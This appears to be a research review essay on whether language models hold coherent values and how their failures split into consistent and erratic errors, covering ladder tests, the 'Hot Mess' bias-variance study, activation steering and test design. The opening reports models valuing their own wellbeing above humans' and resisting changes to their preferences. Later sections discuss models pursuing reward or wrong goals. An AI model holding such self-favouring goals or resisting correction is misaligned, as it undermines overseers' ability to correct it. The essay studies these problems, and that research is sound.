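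The content of the preferences was more worrying than their form. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more averse to futures in which their own preferences had changed, although most of them also ranked coercive power low. The researchers concluded that value systems have emerged in language models.

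Critics doubt that the choices reveal so much. *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, a forum discussion, quotes a comment by Mazeika that letting models reason first brings the exchange rates much closer to 1. The discussion concludes that the effect disappears in reasoning models, a stronger claim than the comment makes. Forcing a choice may also create preferences that weren't there. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended, and between 48% and 100% of their stated preferences were neutral. Neutral answers don't prove indifference, however, because post-training may have taught the models to avoid taking sides.

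*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. The researchers took statements from the earlier study and wrote a seven-step "ladder" for each, in which one desirable feature grows stronger. A ladder about the press, for instance, might run from total censorship to full legal protection. A model that prefers partial protection to another outcome should also prefer full protection to that outcome. If it doesn't, its preferences form a cycle, since it also prefers full protection to partial protection.

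After an audit left 100 ladders, every step was compared with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A ladder passed against a statement if the model chose each step at least as often as the steps below it. The average pass rate across 16 configurations was 59.5%. The table shows the models tested with reasoning both off and on.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
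| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 in both conditions, which counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. Reasoning helped all three GPT models considerably but made GLM-4.5 worse. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher one 97.3% of the time, so they could usually recognise the better option.

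One changed answer out of 20 can lower the pass rate by failing a ladder that otherwise rises steadily. But a model whose answers don't respond to the ladder at all passes, because its results never fall. Opus 4.6 had the highest score and also unusually flat results. The study is good evidence that a utility function fitted to one set of choices can fail on slightly different ones, but it doesn't rank the models reliably.

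A coherent ranking may also have little influence on a model's work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices and predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then asked the models to write competition entries in the form of essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who hadn't seen the promise compared entries written for an outcome the model ranked high with entries written for one it ranked low. Entries for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Telling a model how important it was to do well produced the better entry 76.8% of the time.

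The models did respond to some consequences. When success would fund something harmful, their entries beat those written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. So Zhou and Ackerman's result concerns differences within each model's ranking, and doesn't show that models are indifferent to the consequences of their work. A model's preferences could also matter without affecting its effort, for example if an agent acted on its ranking when choosing whom to hire or which project to fund.

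Even perfect coherence would not determine a model's goals. Suppose a model assigns a utility of 10 to curing a disease, 0 to doing nothing and −10 to spreading the disease. If we reverse every sign, the preferences are just as transitive and no more vulnerable to a money pump, but the model now ranks spreading the disease highest. A system can also be coherent without having preferences about anything beyond its task. A chess engine ranks only legal moves, however strong it becomes, so its preferences don't cover anything outside the game. Training a model to be coherent without examining what it prefers could make a bad goal more dangerous by removing contradictions that interfere with pursuing it.

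### Consistent failures and erratic ones

When an agent does something harmful, it may have pursued the wrong goal or it may have blundered in pursuit of the right one. A single choice can't separate these explanations. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's preferences and its errors together, from 15 kinds of choice task. It assumes that better options are more likely but that the model occasionally picks at random. In the usual form of this rule, the probability of choosing option i out of n is:

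$$P(i) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{U_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{U_j/\tau}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{n}$$

U is the utility of an option, τ is the amount of noise in comparing options, and ε is the rate of random lapses. When τ = 1 and there are no lapses, a model choosing between two options picks the better one 73% of the time if its utility is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if its utility is higher by 3. Mistakes caused by noise therefore become rarer as the stakes rise, whereas a model with the wrong utilities chooses the wrong option more reliably.

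Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of failure to expect from more capable models. They divided error into squared bias and variance, as statisticians do for any estimate. Here bias means a tendency to give a particular wrong answer, and variance is how much the answers differ when the same model attempts the same task repeatedly. Their main measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of error that comes from variance:

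$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

Variance in a model's answers is different from violating a coherence norm. A model that always assigns 60% probability to both an event and its negation has no variance, but a bookmaker could still sell it a pair of bets that together guarantee it a loss.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The share of error from variance rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Because harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer attempts, though these were about as accurate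 as the shorter ones. In larger Qwen3 models, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions but a similar or larger share on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that their paper shifts from the technical meaning of "incoherence" to the ordinary one. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 40 and a variance of 60, and a larger model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 9. The share of error from variance rises from 60% to 90%, but the larger model's behaviour varies far less. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the experiments on reasoning length don't settle the original paper's conclusion. Long reasoning might cause erratic answers,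 or a model whose reasoning has gone wrong might reason for longer.

The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with well-defined right answers, and believe that training had rewarded the intended behaviour on them. A model that pursued reward or some other unintended goal could still answer a chemistry question correctly. They acknowledge that where developers reward the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would get closer to the wrong target. Although the study therefore gives good reason to prepare for erratic failures, it gives little reason to stop preparing for consistent ones.

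Random errors and systematic errors call for different safeguards. If a model randomly chooses the wrong file to delete in 30% of attempts, taking the majority choice from 11 independent attempts reduces the error rate to 8%. If the model chooses that file because deleting it serves a goal, all 11 attempts will agree, and voting won't correct the error. In Hägele and colleagues' experiment on science questions, averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged.

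Voting becomes impractical once an agent acts in the world, since nobody can undo a sent payment and try again. An agent with a 1% chance of an uncorrected error at each step also has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. Backups, spending limits and human approval before irreversible actions reduce the harm from such errors. A consistent wrong goal instead requires examining what the developer rewarded, testing the model where its suspected goal and the user's conflict, and having a person or a different model check its work. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that even erratic failures have several causes with different remedies, so knowing the variance isn't enough to choose a remedy.

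### Which biases to remove

Developers can't decide which biases to train away using either standard alone. A coherence test shows that a model's answer depends on some feature of the question, such as a number or the order of the options. The model should ignore that feature only if it gives no useful information in the conditions where the model is used. The order of two job applications normally gives none, but the asking price of a house gives some, as does the proportion of drug pairs that don't interact. A user's suggestion is useful unless the user says it is a guess.

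Crude corrections remove the useful response along with the harmful one, as Gupta and colleagues found when they cut a model's attention to hints. Huang and colleagues tried a more targeted method, activation steering. They compared a model's internal state after prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut with its state after prompts that discouraged it. The average difference gives a direction v, which they subtracted while the model was answering:

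$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here h is the internal state and α is the strength of the correction. The method reduced biased responses by 26% to 32% in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024. Llama's scores on 25 tests of general ability fell by less than one percentage point. Qwen's fell by 19 points when the method corrected judgment biases such as anchoring, but by only about one point when it corrected the model's preference for the first option.

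The learned directions probably did not capture the biases themselves. Random directions reduced bias too, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one family of biases also worked about as well on the others. Disturbing a model may make it less responsive to many features of a prompt, which would lower its bias score and could also explain Qwen's losses. It might be better to train on pairs of questions that contain the same kind of number, where one question makes the number informative and the other states that it is random. The model would then have to learn when to use an anchor.

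Ajayi and colleagues found that models were least consistent about personal freedom and religion, and most consistent about saving lives and species. They suggest that the models may be faithfully reproducing disagreements in their training text. If so, the inconsistency fits the text, and removing it means deciding which side the model should take on disputed moral questions. Mazeika and colleagues addressed this by retraining a model towards the preferences of a citizens' assembly simulated from census profiles. This reduced the model's political bias, including in new scenarios, but no actual citizens had deliberated about what the model should value.

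Some failures remain even if the values are right. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, define "rational value risk" as the gap between the utility of the best possible responses and the utility of the responses a model gives:

$$R = E[U(\text{best response})] - E[U(\text{actual response})]$$

In Tülu-3-8B, an open model, the risk on school mathematics was 0.412 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.142 after preference tuning and 0.139 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. On a harder set of problems, increasing the number of votes from 2 to 32 also lowered the risk, from 0.333 to 0.182. Much of the error was therefore erratic, but a good part of it remained after voting.

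This measure of risk doesn't separate wrong values from poor pursuit of the right ones, though the distinction is useful. On mathematics, the best response always scores 1, so the risk is the share of wrong answers, whatever caused them. On conversation, Qian and He used a stronger model's answers as a stand-in for the best response. One model then had a slightly negative risk, which would be impossible if the stand-in were really the best.

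### Where to look for failures

Qian and He's results also show how much a model's result depends on the test questions. Qwen2.5-72B had a risk of 0.062 on a familiar set of mathematics problems and 0.885 on recent competition problems. Someone who judges a model by ecological fit would first ask what people will use it for, and draw test questions from those uses. Paleka and colleagues did something similar when they discarded unlikely combinations of events, such as a question linking the value of SpaceX to rice production in Sri Lanka.

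A representative sample can easily miss rare failures. If a model fails in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure. At a million conversations a day, the same model would fail about 100 times. The teleological approach suggests looking for rare failures in tasks that seldom appear in the training text and in questions whose right answer is unlikely text. Deliberately searching for failures can be much more efficient than random sampling. When Fluri and colleagues used an algorithm to search for chess positions that Leela would rate inconsistently, they found up to nine times as many failures as with random positions.

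Testers need both a sample of ordinary use and a deliberate search for rare tasks and unlikely answers, and they have to keep the two sets of results separate. Suppose rare tasks make up 1% of use but 20% of a test, and a model fails on 40% of them and on 2% of the rest. The model will fail on 9.6% of the test but on only about 2.4% of tasks in use. Weighting each group by its share of use corrects the estimate. If failures on rare tasks do more harm, testers should weight for that too and report the weights.

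Many of these tests don't need an expert to grade them. To test a model that copies prescriptions into patients' records, a tester could replace a common drug with a rare one whose name differs by a letter or two, and check whether the model copies the rare name correctly. Where nobody knows the right answer, as with a forecast about an unusual disease, the tester can still ask for the probability of an outbreak and, in a separate conversation, the probability of no outbreak, then check whether the two add up to 100%.
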